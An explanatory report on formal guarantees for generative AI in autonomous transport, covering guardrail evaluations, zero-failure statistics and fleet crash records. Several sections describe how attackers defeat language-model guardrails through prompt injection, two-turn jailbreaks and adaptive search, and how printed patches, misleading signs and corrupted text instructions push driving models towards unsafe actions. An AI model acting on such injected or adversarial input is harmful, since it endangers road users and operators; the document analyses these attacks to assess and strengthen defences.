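# What can be formally guaranteed about generative AI in autonomous transport

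## Generative models in transport and the meaning of a guarantee

Generative artificial intelligence is software that learns patterns from large bodies of data to produce new text, images or plans of action. Road transport already used an older kind of machine learning. Engineers traditionally built automated vehicles as a chain of separate modules: one found the lanes, signs and pedestrians, the next predicted how everyone would move, another chose a path, and the last controlled the steering and brakes. The learned parts of this chain mostly chose labels from a fixed list, such as which of a few dozen known signs appears in a camera image. A generative component is a model inside a vehicle or traffic system that instead produces text, images, trajectories or actions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how research has moved from the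 modular chain towards systems that engineers train as a whole for the final driving task. Generative planners are among the newest of these systems.

Where the generative component sits in such a system strongly affects what the makers can guarantee and how much the guarantee matters. A wrong trajectory in traffic can do more harm than a wrong sentence on an operator's screen.

### Where generative components sit

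The least intrusive role for generative models in transport is giving advice. Roadside units are radio-equipped boxes that exchange messages with passing vehicles, known as V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") communication. In *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Dewangan and Msahli (2026) study language models that summarise these messages and help human operators decide what to do. The models are outside the control loops that brake or steer. Dewangan and Msahli tested their design on simulated messages, so the roadside version is still research.

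Traffic offices are further along. The California Department of Technology's *From Hours to Minutes* (2026), an award nomination, reports that the state's transport department, Caltrans, has had a generative system called Traffic Mobility Insights in production since August 2025. Engineers ask questions in plain English about 10 terabytes of roadway data and nearly 1,500 policy documents, and most answers arrive in under 45 seconds. Staff review every output before it informs a decision. Caltrans' *Innovations in Transportation* (2025), an October memo, still called the project a pilot, so "in production" is best read as the state's own label. A Southwest Research Institute research project that ran until October 2025 connected several language-model agents (models that can call software tools) to a state's existing traffic management system, where they can collect live data and also perform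 actions such as displaying a camera feed.

The second role is driving itself. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and text and outputs driving or robot actions. At least one is on public roads. XPENG (2026), a Chinese carmaker, began rolling out its XOS 6.3.0 software in China on 22 September 2026, which includes the latest version of its VLA 2.0 model. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup with XOS 6.3.0* (2026) describes this as the full rollout. In a November release, XPENG (2026) places VLA 2.0 in the fast layer of its architecture, which interprets the surroundings and turns that interpretation into actions. 黄 (2026), in *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆*, reports for the Chinese outlet Yicai that XPENG is adapting and validating the system in Europe and plans to deliver its driver assistance to customers worldwide from 2027.

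Other VLAs are still models for developers to build on. The chip company NVIDIA describes its Alpamayo 1, which has 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), as an open research foundation. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) explains that the first Alpamayo models do not run in the vehicle but serve as teacher models from which developers derive smaller ones. A smaller model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, followed in November with 2 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents it as a starting point for onboard systems. The model writes out its reasoning only when a scene calls for it, while a second network produces the trajectory.

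World models are the third kind. A world model is a generative model that predicts how a scene will develop, and developers use it for planning or simulation. Waymo (2026), which operates robotaxis in the United States, built its version on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. The Waymo World Model generates matching camera images and lidar readings (lidar measures distance with laser light), and engineers can change a scene with a text prompt, a different driving input or a new road layout. This lets them test the driving software on events that a fleet would almost never record, such as a tornado or an elephant. The Waymo Driver, the software that steers, has covered nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, while the world model runs off the road and supplies the simulated scenes.

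Some research systems use a world model to help decide how to drive. WoTE, for example, generates several candidate trajectories, predicts what would follow from each, and chooses one by score. Guan and colleagues class the evidence for WoTE as limited, meaning that it comes mainly from benchmarks rather than from full driving in which other traffic reacts.

### Accident and attack

Any of these components can fail by accident. US regulators are examining the role of Tesla's partial self-driving software in several crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to Boston 25 News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears*. Jalopnik's *ID Bust* (2026) mentions the same company's system misreading speed limits in Belgium. These failures, which are only suspected in the crash cases, count as accidental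 whatever type of model was involved.

In a deliberate attack, someone chooses an input because it makes the system fail. An attacker might put tape on a speed-limit sign, or write a roadside message with a hidden instruction for the language model that will read it, which is called prompt injection. Cryptography only partly protects against prompt injection. Dewangan and Msahli allow for attackers who are credentialed insiders, whose malicious messages carry valid signatures.

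The distinction between chance failures and attacks changes what counts as evidence. Suppose a planner fails on one in a billion of the scenes that ordinary traffic produces. That rate may be tolerable for accidents, because fog and glare produce the failing scene only by chance. But an attacker who finds that scene can stage it every day. The average failure rate over ordinary driving is then very weak evidence of safety, and we need to know whether a failing input exists within the attacker's reach and how hard it is to find.

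So a security claim has to begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can change, know and try. Dewangan and Msahli's attacker can send the model natural-language text through vehicle messages or companion apps, can hold valid credentials, and can send crafted queries and observe the outputs to extract information. The attacker cannot forge signatures. Dewangan and Msahli exclude radio jamming and replayed messages, which is reasonable, but it means their results provide no evidence about jamming.

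### Tests and certificates

The usual measure of resistance to attack is the attack success rate: the share of attack attempts in a test that cause the unwanted outcome. Write f for the component, x₁ to xₙ for the attempts, and U for the set of unsafe outputs. Then

attack success rate = (number of attempts xᵢ for which f(xᵢ) lies in U) / n.

Dewangan and Msahli use this formula under the name "intrusion acceptance success rate" and gloss it as the probability that malicious inputs get past every defence. That gloss is generous. The fraction is a fact about n attempts, and it estimates a probability only if the attempts are random draws from the attacks that the system will actually meet. (The pair are more careful about their own result of zero successes in 500 trials, which they decline to call a theoretical guarantee.)

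A specification is a precise statement of the property a system must satisfy, such as a condition φ(x, y) that is true when y is an acceptable output for input x. A certificate is a proof that the property holds for every input in a defined set S. The proof may be exact or hold at a stated confidence. Methods that rely on random sampling give the second kind because they have a small, known chance of issuing a wrong certificate, but their claim still concerns all of S. V2X messages also carry cryptographic certificates that identify the sender, and regulators certify vehicles against standards, but neither of those is a proof about a model's behaviour.

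In symbols, a test in which nothing went wrong establishes

φ(x₁, f(x₁)) and φ(x₂, f(x₂)) and … and φ(xₙ, f(xₙ)),

while a certificate establishes

φ(x, f(x)) for every x in S.

The certificate implies the test result whenever the tested inputs belong to S. Passing the test proves the certified claim only if the test covered all of S. Testing is still valuable because a single failure inside S refutes that claim.

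Testing every possible input is infeasible even for a small image. Suppose an attacker can make each pixel of a 32-by-32 greyscale photograph, far smaller than any car camera delivers, up to two brightness levels lighter or darker. Each of the 1,024 pixels then has five possible values, which gives 5¹⁰²⁴ images, more than 10⁷¹⁵. A proof has to cover all of these images at once, by reasoning about the arithmetic inside the network or about some structure around it.

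Unlike most classifiers, many generative models sample their output at random, so the same prompt can yield different answers. A successful trial on input x₁ therefore shows only that one draw was acceptable. For a stronger guarantee, the specification must fix the random numbers, require every possible draw to be acceptable, or limit the probability of an unacceptable one.

A statistical claim, for instance that φ holds for at least 99% of the inputs drawn from a stated source, falls between a finite test and a claim about all of S. Such claims can be rigorous, but they depend on an assumption about where inputs come from, which an attacker has no reason to follow.

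### Four questions about one road sign

Any guarantee can be analysed by asking what property it concerns, which inputs it covers, whether it applies to the model or the whole system, and what assumptions it depends on.

In an invented example, two teams evaluate a conventional classifier that reads 30 km/h signs. One team photographs 300 such signs with stickers on them and finds that the classifier outputs "30" every time. The other takes a single clean photograph and proves that no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel alters the output. The size of change that a proof covers is its certified radius. Both types of claim are common in the literature.

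| Question | Sticker test | Pixel certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The output is "30" | The output stays "30" |
| Inputs | The 300 photographs | Every image within two brightness levels per pixel of one photograph |
| Object | The classifier | The classifier |
| Assumptions | None for the 300 photographs; for other stickers, that they resemble the tested ones | The network in the car computes the same function as the network in the proof |

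The certificate covers far more images than the test, but none with the stickers that the first team tried. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the image lies outside S. Images with fog or low sun will usually lie outside S too. A larger set of inputs therefore helps only if it contains the inputs that the threat model allows.

The third row holds the bigger gap for a passenger, who cares about the car's speed rather than the classifier's output. If the car compares the sign with a stored map, a wrong reading may do no harm. The car may also read the sign correctly and still fail to slow down. Extending a statement about the model to the vehicle requires a further argument about everything downstream, including any runtime monitor, a simpler component that checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones.

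### Why generated output is harder to specify

The property was easy to write down for the classifier because the sign shows 30, so only one output is acceptable. A VLA that sees the same sign outputs a trajectory for the next few seconds, and many trajectories are acceptable. Which ones are acceptable depends on the rest of the scene. For example, a lorry close behind affects how early and how hard the car should brake, and the sign may apply to the exit rather than the car's lane.

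Guan and colleagues give the example of an unprotected turn, where a driver may wait, creep forward or go, depending on subtle cues from other traffic. A recording of human driving shows only one driver's choice in one situation, so it cannot establish which choice is right. If a specification required plans to stay close to the recording, safe alternatives would fail. Bad compromises could also score well: if half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average of their paths runs into it. This is partly why newer planners generate several candidate futures instead of one. But the candidates are useful only if the planner ranks the safe ones above the unsafe ones, and Guan and colleagues treat how to evaluate such plans as an open question.

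Text has the same difficulty in a different form. On an icy road, "Ice ahead, slow down" and "Reduce speed: icy road" are both fine, but "No ice ahead" may be deadly even though it shares most of its words with the first. Dewangan and Msahli address part of this by making the language model output a structured record that software can check before anything acts on it. Some of the specification then becomes exact, since the action must come from a permitted list and the fields must have the right format, but these checks cannot determine whether there is ice. In their experiments, a lighter defence that mostly checked format blocked malformed outputs but failed to stop misuse of tools when the output was well formed.

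A VLA that writes out its reasoning produces both text and a trajectory, and Guan and colleagues list a mismatch between explanation and action among the risks. Even with a proof that the text always mentions the 30 km/h limit, the trajectory could still exceed it.

In practice, a specification can set limits that every acceptable output must respect, rather than name the one right output. This works better for trajectories than for raw steering commands, since software can check a planned path for collisions, departures from the drivable area and excessive speed. Such limits still refer to the true positions of other road users, which the vehicle knows only through its sensors. A car could also easily satisfy them in useless ways, such as by never moving, so a specification for driving must also require progress. How much progress is reasonable again depends on the scene.

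## Attack tests and what zero successes shows

Dewangan and Msahli's August 2026 preprint reports a perfect score on an attack test, and enough other numbers to check what that score shows.

### A guardrail with a perfect score

The Guarded-V2X system uses five layers to protect a language model. A rule filter searches incoming text for known injection phrases, forbidden encodings and look-alike characters. A classifier with 110 million parameters then scores the text's risk from 0 to 1, and the system blocks text that scores too high. A language model with 13 billion parameters has to answer with a structured record that software can validate. The model can retrieve background documents only from a cryptographically signed collection. Finally, a group of judges, some rules and some language models, votes on the proposed action. The judges receive only the type of action, a risk score and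 the name of the tool, so an attacker cannot write to them directly.

Dewangan and Msahli built their simulated messages from templates for roadside advisories, operator instructions and maintenance notices. Scripts turned some of these into attacks by inserting words, switching languages or corrupting the format, and people checked that the results still made sense. The full set has 20,000 messages, half of them attacks.

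The main result is for two-turn attacks, in which one message sets up a permissive context and the next makes the forbidden request. Each of six unguarded models gave 3 unsafe answers in 500 trials, a rate of 0.6%. Guarded-V2X gave none, but the preprint does not present this as a formal guarantee. For the other attack families in the same stage, such as instructions buried in long documents, the preprint reports only that the success rate stayed below 5%. Guarded-V2X wrongly blocked 2.7% of harmless messages, which matters because a guardrail that blocked every message would also stop every attack.

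The baseline is odd because all six models failed exactly three times, even though they include models as different as GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and GPT-4.5-Turbo. Perhaps the same three trials succeeded every time and the rest were too weak to work on any model. Direct injections in an earlier stage were much stronger. They succeeded every time against unguarded models, and 55–58% got past an early configuration of Guarded-V2X that had an uncalibrated classifier and no judges.

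Some of the preprint's figures also contradict each other. On the same two-turn benchmark, it reports a reduction of 34.1 percentage points relative to GPT-4.5-Turbo, which is impossible from a rate of 0.6%. It also reports this improvement as a relative reduction of 98.6%. Together, the two reductions imply a baseline of about 34.6% and a remaining rate of about 0.5%, neither of which matches the reported counts. Three competing guardrails score between 8.4% and 11.2%, which would make them far worse than no guardrail. Presumably some of these figures come from a different set of trials. The counts of 0 and 3 in 500 are the ones to analyse because they are the most specific and the conclusion repeats them.

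### What 500 clean trials can rule out

Suppose that every trial succeeds with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n trials fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would be a surprise, and by convention statisticians reject any p that would make it less than 5% likely. The borderline value solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

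The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This value, called the zero-failure bound, is the highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with no failures in n independent trials.

| Clean trials | Zero-failure bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.60% |
| 5,000 | 0.060% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

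For 500 trials the bound is about 0.6%, the same rate Dewangan and Msahli observed for the unprotected models. So the perfect score only just rules out failure rates above that of the unprotected models.

Fisher's exact test compares the two groups directly. It asks how often chance alone would split the successes this unevenly if the guardrail made no difference. There were 3 successes in 1,000 trials, and the chance that all 3 land in the unguarded half is

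(500 × 499 × 498) / (1,000 × 999 × 998) ≈ 0.125,

about the same as three heads in a row. An equally lopsided result in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.25. Researchers usually ask for less than 0.05. Pooling the six unguarded models gives 18 successes in 3,000 trials, but a useless guardrail would still record zero in its own 500 about 6% of the time. Pooling also overstates the evidence if all six models faced the same attacks.

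Successful attacks were too rare for a test of this size to show whether Guarded-V2X works. With twice as many trials and the same rates, the result would have been 0 against 6 in 1,000, and the p-value would have fallen to about 0.03.

The same equation gives an attacker's chance of succeeding over repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6%, then 500 independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. A low success rate per attempt is therefore not very reassuring when messages are easy to send and one success is enough. Limiting how many messages a sender can submit would reduce this risk.

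To get the bound down to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million clean trials. At four seconds per response, roughly what the preprint reports for its slower cases, one machine would take more than four months, but a hundred machines could finish in a day or two. The computing is affordable, but devising 3 million really different attacks would be much harder.

### Why the bound fails against an attacker

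The calculation assumed independent trials, and trials built from shared templates are not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 trials came from 25 templates with 20 variants each. If all the variants of a template succeed or fail together, the test contains only 25 independent trials, and the zero-failure bound rises from 0.6% to 11%. For a less extreme case, survey statisticians use the correction

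effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ρ = 0.5, the 500 trials are worth about 48, and the bound is roughly 6%. Dewangan and Msahli did keep the templates for evaluation separate from those for calibration. This guards against tuning the system to the test, but it does not make the variants of one template independent.

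Even with independent trials, p is an average over the inputs the testers generated, whereas an attacker chooses inputs on purpose. As with the planner that fails on one scene in a billion, p can be tiny even if one particular message works every time, and the attacker can reuse that message against every roadside unit with the same software.

The average can shift even when nobody is choosing inputs to make the system fail. Dewangan and Msahli tested their classifier on attacks made from 500 real roadside advisories. It missed 4.2% of them, compared with 2.0% on the simulated data.

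In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets a particular defence and revises the attack after each failure. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, in which misleading signs were shown to DriveLM, a research driving system that reasons about camera images in words. When someone held up a sign that read "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing, DriveLM correctly decided to stop. The same word in slightly different colours made it go. A tester who had stopped after the first sign would have recorded zero successes.

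### Defences that later attacks overturned

Many published defences looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint that reviews this history for image classifiers, recounts how Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single machine learning conference in 2018. Many attacks on neural networks use the gradient to work out how to change each pixel to push the output towards an error. The defences had obscured the gradient without removing the errors, so standard attacks failed and the defences seemed to work. In 2020 Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. Measured robustness fell in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

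A more recent case is diffusion purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and has a generative model clean it up before it reaches the classifier. This is meant to remove any attack. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier evaluations had computed the gradients incorrectly and sampled too few of the defence's random draws. Once they corrected both, the robustness collapsed, even in versions that took a majority vote over several runs.

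In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the most relevant study for language models, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, choosing for each an attack they expected to work. The previously reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. The automated attacks repeatedly generated candidate texts and used the system's responses to improve the next batch. More than 500 people also tried to break some of the defences by hand in an online competition. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

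Two of the defences, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are also among the guardrails that Dewangan and Msahli compared with their own.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model does not follow instructions in it | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 2% | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier that screens text | 8.4%, in Dewangan and Msahli's comparison | Above 90% |
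| PIGuard | Classifier that screens text | 11.2%, in Dewangan and Msahli's comparison | 71% |

The last two rows combine different tasks, so the columns can be compared only roughly. Still, the measured strength of a guardrail clearly depends heavily on who is attacking it.

These attackers had advantages that an attacker in the field might not have. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and against the screening classifiers their search received the classifier's confidence score after every attempt. Someone sending messages to a live roadside unit would get much less feedback and might well be noticed. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them, and that a defence is not secure if it can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster. This seems right for any system that an attacker can copy and study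 offline. If the attacker can only practise on the live system, the effort required matters more, and a guardrail that stops casual attacks has some value, as Nasr and colleagues accept.

Some defences have held up better. Nasr and colleagues credit one approach for image classifiers with meaningful robustness. It searches for new attacks at every training step instead of learning from a fixed collection. The robustness covers only the kinds of attack included in the search.

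Automated adaptive attacks can also miss weaknesses that human attackers find. On a subset of the defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. Dewangan and Msahli leave testing by human attackers to future work.

### Attacks on models that drive

The studies so far mostly concern text. Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text and produce text, and researchers have adapted several of them to recommend driving actions. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models in the CARLA driving simulator. The attacker could submit images and read the answers but knew nothing about the models' internals. The attacker could only place a printed pattern on an existing bus shelter or billboard. In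 one scenario, the car approached a pedestrian on a crossing at 30 km/h, and the pattern was meant to make the model recommend driving on. In the other, the car was travelling at 85 km/h on a motorway, next to a concrete barrier, and the pattern was meant to make the model recommend a right turn.

The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5–76.0% of frames with a pattern, compared with 3.8–6.3% of frames without one. Errors lasted for six to eight frames in a row on average, at two frames per second, so a filter that removes momentary errors would not have caught them. Neighbouring frames from one drive look much alike, so Fernandez and colleagues used a statistical method that allows for this. The results cover only recommendations in a simulator, and the tests did not include a real car with its own emergency braking.

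Burbano and colleagues tested attacks under conditions closer to real driving. They used signs with readable text and ran a search that adjusted the wording and appearance until the sign worked across many images of a scene. The attack's success rate reached 81.8% on DriveLM in simulation and at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle.

A third study, *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026), tests attacks on two VLAs, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and its successor 1.5. The attacker could corrupt only the spelling, capitalisation or word order of the text instruction, much as a bad speech recogniser might. The camera images stayed the same.

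In the open-loop test, which used 195 recorded scenes, the model proposed a trajectory but the car did not follow it. The attacker could try many random corruptions per scene, and the scene counted as a success if any one of them worked. The attacks substantially changed the trajectory in 34% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 12% for Alpamayo 1.5. In the closed-loop test, which used 50 simulated clips, the car followed the model's trajectory, and the results fed into the model's next input. The attacker could not search for a corruption that worked and applied one random corruption each time the model ran. Success rates were still higher, at 72% and 48%, partly because small errors accumulate over a drive. The two tests also define success differently, so the percentages are not directly comparable. With only 50 clips, the 95% confidence interval around the 72% runs from about 58% to 84%.

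An attack counts as a success in the headline figures if the car strayed clearly further from the reference path than it did without the attack. Such a deviation is often harmless, so these figures are not crash rates. In the open-loop test, the successful trajectory attacks on Alpamayo 1 led to a predicted collision in 15.6% of cases, 5.8 percentage points more than with clean text, which is still a serious increase.

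Teymoorianfard and colleagues also tried openly malicious instructions in clean text, which both models largely ignored. A test using only such instructions could have reported very few successes, even though misspelt but innocent text can disrupt the same models. Their defence cleans up the text before the model reads it, and it cut the attack success rate against Alpamayo 1's written reasoning from 84% to 43%. They say it does not address adaptive attacks, so its resistance to them is still unknown, as it was for the 12 defences before Nasr and colleagues tested them.

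All three studies test the model rather than the whole vehicle. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, warns that perception errors can grow as they pass through planning and control, and that static benchmarks rarely capture this. But other parts of the vehicle might instead catch the error.

### Whether layers multiply

A natural response to imperfect defences is to stack them. If two layers each miss 5% of attacks, multiplication suggests that only 0.25% get past both. Dewangan and Msahli use this formula for their layers: the probability that an attack gets through is the product of the individual miss probabilities. But it is valid only if the layers fail independently. In general,

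P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If the second layer misses exactly the same attacks as the first, the last factor is 1, and 5% get through. The second layer has then added nothing. Small correlations matter as well: with a correlation of just 0.1 between the two layers' misses, the joint rate is about 0.73%, nearly three times the independent figure. (Layers that tend to miss different attacks would do better than 0.25%.)

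Dewangan and Msahli acknowledge the problem and call their formula optimistic. They argue that joint failures appear to be rare, since nothing got through in the two-turn trials. This is weak support, because only 3 of those 500 attacks worked even with none of the layers in place. The design also gives a reason to expect correlated failures. The judges receive a risk score, and if this is the classifier's score, as the name suggests, then any text that fools the classifier also gives the judges a misleadingly low score.

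Using different models for the layers may not help much either. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested patterns designed for one of three driving models on the other two. In the crossing scenario, a pattern succeeded 72–84% of the time against the model it was made for and 58–72% of the time against the others. Unsafe recommendations were rare in all three models without a pattern, so the high rates reflect a shared weakness. Fernandez and colleagues trace most of it to the vision encoder, the part of each model that turns the camera image into numbers. Patterns still succeeded 58–64% of the time when the models' predictions were combined. The effect is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact percentages are uncertain because the study used only five drives for each combination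 of pattern, model and scenario. Even five drives with no failures would give an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate.

Transfer also weakens the objection that real attackers get little feedback. An attacker could develop a pattern offline on a public model and then put it up beside a road without knowing which model the passing cars use.

An adaptive attacker deliberately makes the layers' failures correlated. After finding a text that passes the first layer, the attacker keeps whatever made it pass and varies the rest until it also passes the second. The relevant factor is then the success rate of this search, which can be close to 1 even if the layers' errors on ordinary test data are unrelated. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined.

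Layers are more likely to fail separately if they rely on different information. For example, a sticker on a sign doesn't affect a stored map of speed limits. Another option is to limit what the model can output, which supports proofs under the right conditions. There is also a theorem about whether any finite stack of guardrails can be enough.

### What a failed search is worth

One working injection refutes the claim that a guardrail blocks all injections, and it gives the developers something concrete to fix. But a pattern that fools a model in CARLA shows only that the model can be fooled under those conditions, and a claim about the whole vehicle could still be true.

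A failed attack is informative only if it had a good chance of succeeding. The simplest way to check is to run the attack on the unprotected system first. If it succeeds 90% of the time there and never with the guardrail, the guardrail has clearly stopped that attack. Dewangan and Msahli's two-turn attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time on unprotected models, so the guardrail had almost nothing to stop. Their direct injections would be a much better test because they always worked on unprotected models.

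How much a failed search for attacks shows also depends on who did the searching, and with what. Nasr and colleagues recommend that human attackers get full details of the defence, and that researchers make their defences easy for others to attack. A month of failure by skilled outsiders who know the design is much better evidence than a failed script that runs through old attacks. Even so, Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". There is no sound way to convert that month into a probability that no attack exists, because nobody knows how the remaining attacks are distributed or how hard they are to find.

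A developer can still report such a result honestly by describing the search. For example, the report could state that ten specialists, each with full access to the design and 100,000 queries, found no message that triggered an unauthorised action. This claim is narrow, but it allows a buyer or regulator to compare the testers with the attackers they expect, which a 0% success rate alone does not.

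## Driving records and simulation

Records of ordinary driving have two advantages over the attack tests. The inputs come from real traffic, so nobody has to invent them, and the records cover the whole vehicle instead of one model inside it. But the worst outcomes are rare, so measuring how often they happen takes an enormous amount of driving.

### How many miles without a death

The zero-failure bound carries over directly if each mile counts as a trial. For a rate of r deaths per mile, it gives

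miles needed = 3 / r.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The road safety regulator NHTSA (2026) estimates the rate for 2025 at 1.10, which reduces the required distance to 273 million miles.

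Any death during the test increases the required distance. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 after one death, 6.30 after two and 7.75 after three, so the distance grows to about 431, 572 and 705 million miles respectively.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes longer still. Kalra and Paddock calculate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, average human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better fleet about 43. The difference of 11 is only slightly larger than chance variation would explain.

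A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the first 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Fleets have since grown large enough to cover that distance, but they drove most of it while carrying the public, so people were exposed to the risk before the evidence was available.

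### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers faced a harder version of this problem earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait 114 years on average for one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

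The safety target for cars is easier to meet. At 30 miles per hour, the American road death rate is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving, roughly 3,300 times the failure rate in the flight example. A large fleet can test for a rate this high, but not for the one in the flight example.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they have already fixed. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six bug fixes. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes. But the late bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

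Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), partly by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior (a distribution of belief before the test) and updates it on the results. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without failure

P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s).

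A system that has run for a million hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running another million without failure. With 99.9% confidence, it can be expected to run without failure for only about another thousand hours.

### What prior evidence can save

Nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it, so a flat prior may be too pessimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use earlier evidence without specifying a full prior. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the true rate is at or below some very good value ε. The method then takes the least favourable prior that fits this statement: the good cases are only just as good as ε, and all the others lie just above the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. For 95% confidence after driving without a death, this gives

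miles needed = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Suppose p is Kalra and Paddock's human rate and ε is a hundredth of it.

| Prior confidence θ that the car is 100 times safer than required | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The 69 million miles agrees with the figure in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), which compares it with the classical 275 million. Prior evidence can therefore cut the required distance by three quarters, but only when the assessor is already nearly convinced. An assessor who starts at even odds needs almost as many miles as the classical calculation requires, and a sceptic needs more.

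The saving also disappears once deaths occur. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a case with 43 deaths, the number expected in Kalra and Paddock's 5 billion miles. The conservative method then needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods. Deaths are very unlikely if the car is as safe as the assessor had hoped, so each one makes it more probable that the car is less safe than that.

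The result depends on the evidence behind θ. One of the researchers behind this work concedes in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the prior confidence. For a conventional brake controller, that prior might rest on design reviews and the history of similar parts. Nobody wrote down a generative planner's rules, and few of its predecessors have long records, so 90% prior confidence that it is a hundred times safer than necessary would be a very strong assumption.

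### The record of one driverless fleet

Waymo has the largest public record of this kind in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five metropolitan areas. This almost equals the 273 million miles in the zero-death calculation, but it does not show how Waymo's death rate compares with the national rate, because Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has too few miles to judge them. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets.

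The outcomes it does report are less severe and much more common. Waymo's crashes come from the reports NHTSA requires of operators. The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic volumes for passenger vehicles in the same areas, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. The comparison counts every crash in which a Waymo made contact, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
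|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals here are based on the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. They are a little too narrow because the calculation leaves out uncertainty in the human benchmark.

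The peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is older and covers less distance, at 56.7 million miles. It reports statistically significant reductions in all three outcomes. The largest fall was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% lower (interval 87–99%) and airbag crashes 91% lower (76–98%).

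Many human drivers never report their crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The adjusted human rate would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference between Waymo and human drivers, which seems very unlikely.

An outside analysis had similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, had people read the crash reports and decide which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo vehicles rear-ended others 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than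 people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that injury crashes were 81% lower over about 50 million miles, close to Waymo's own figure.

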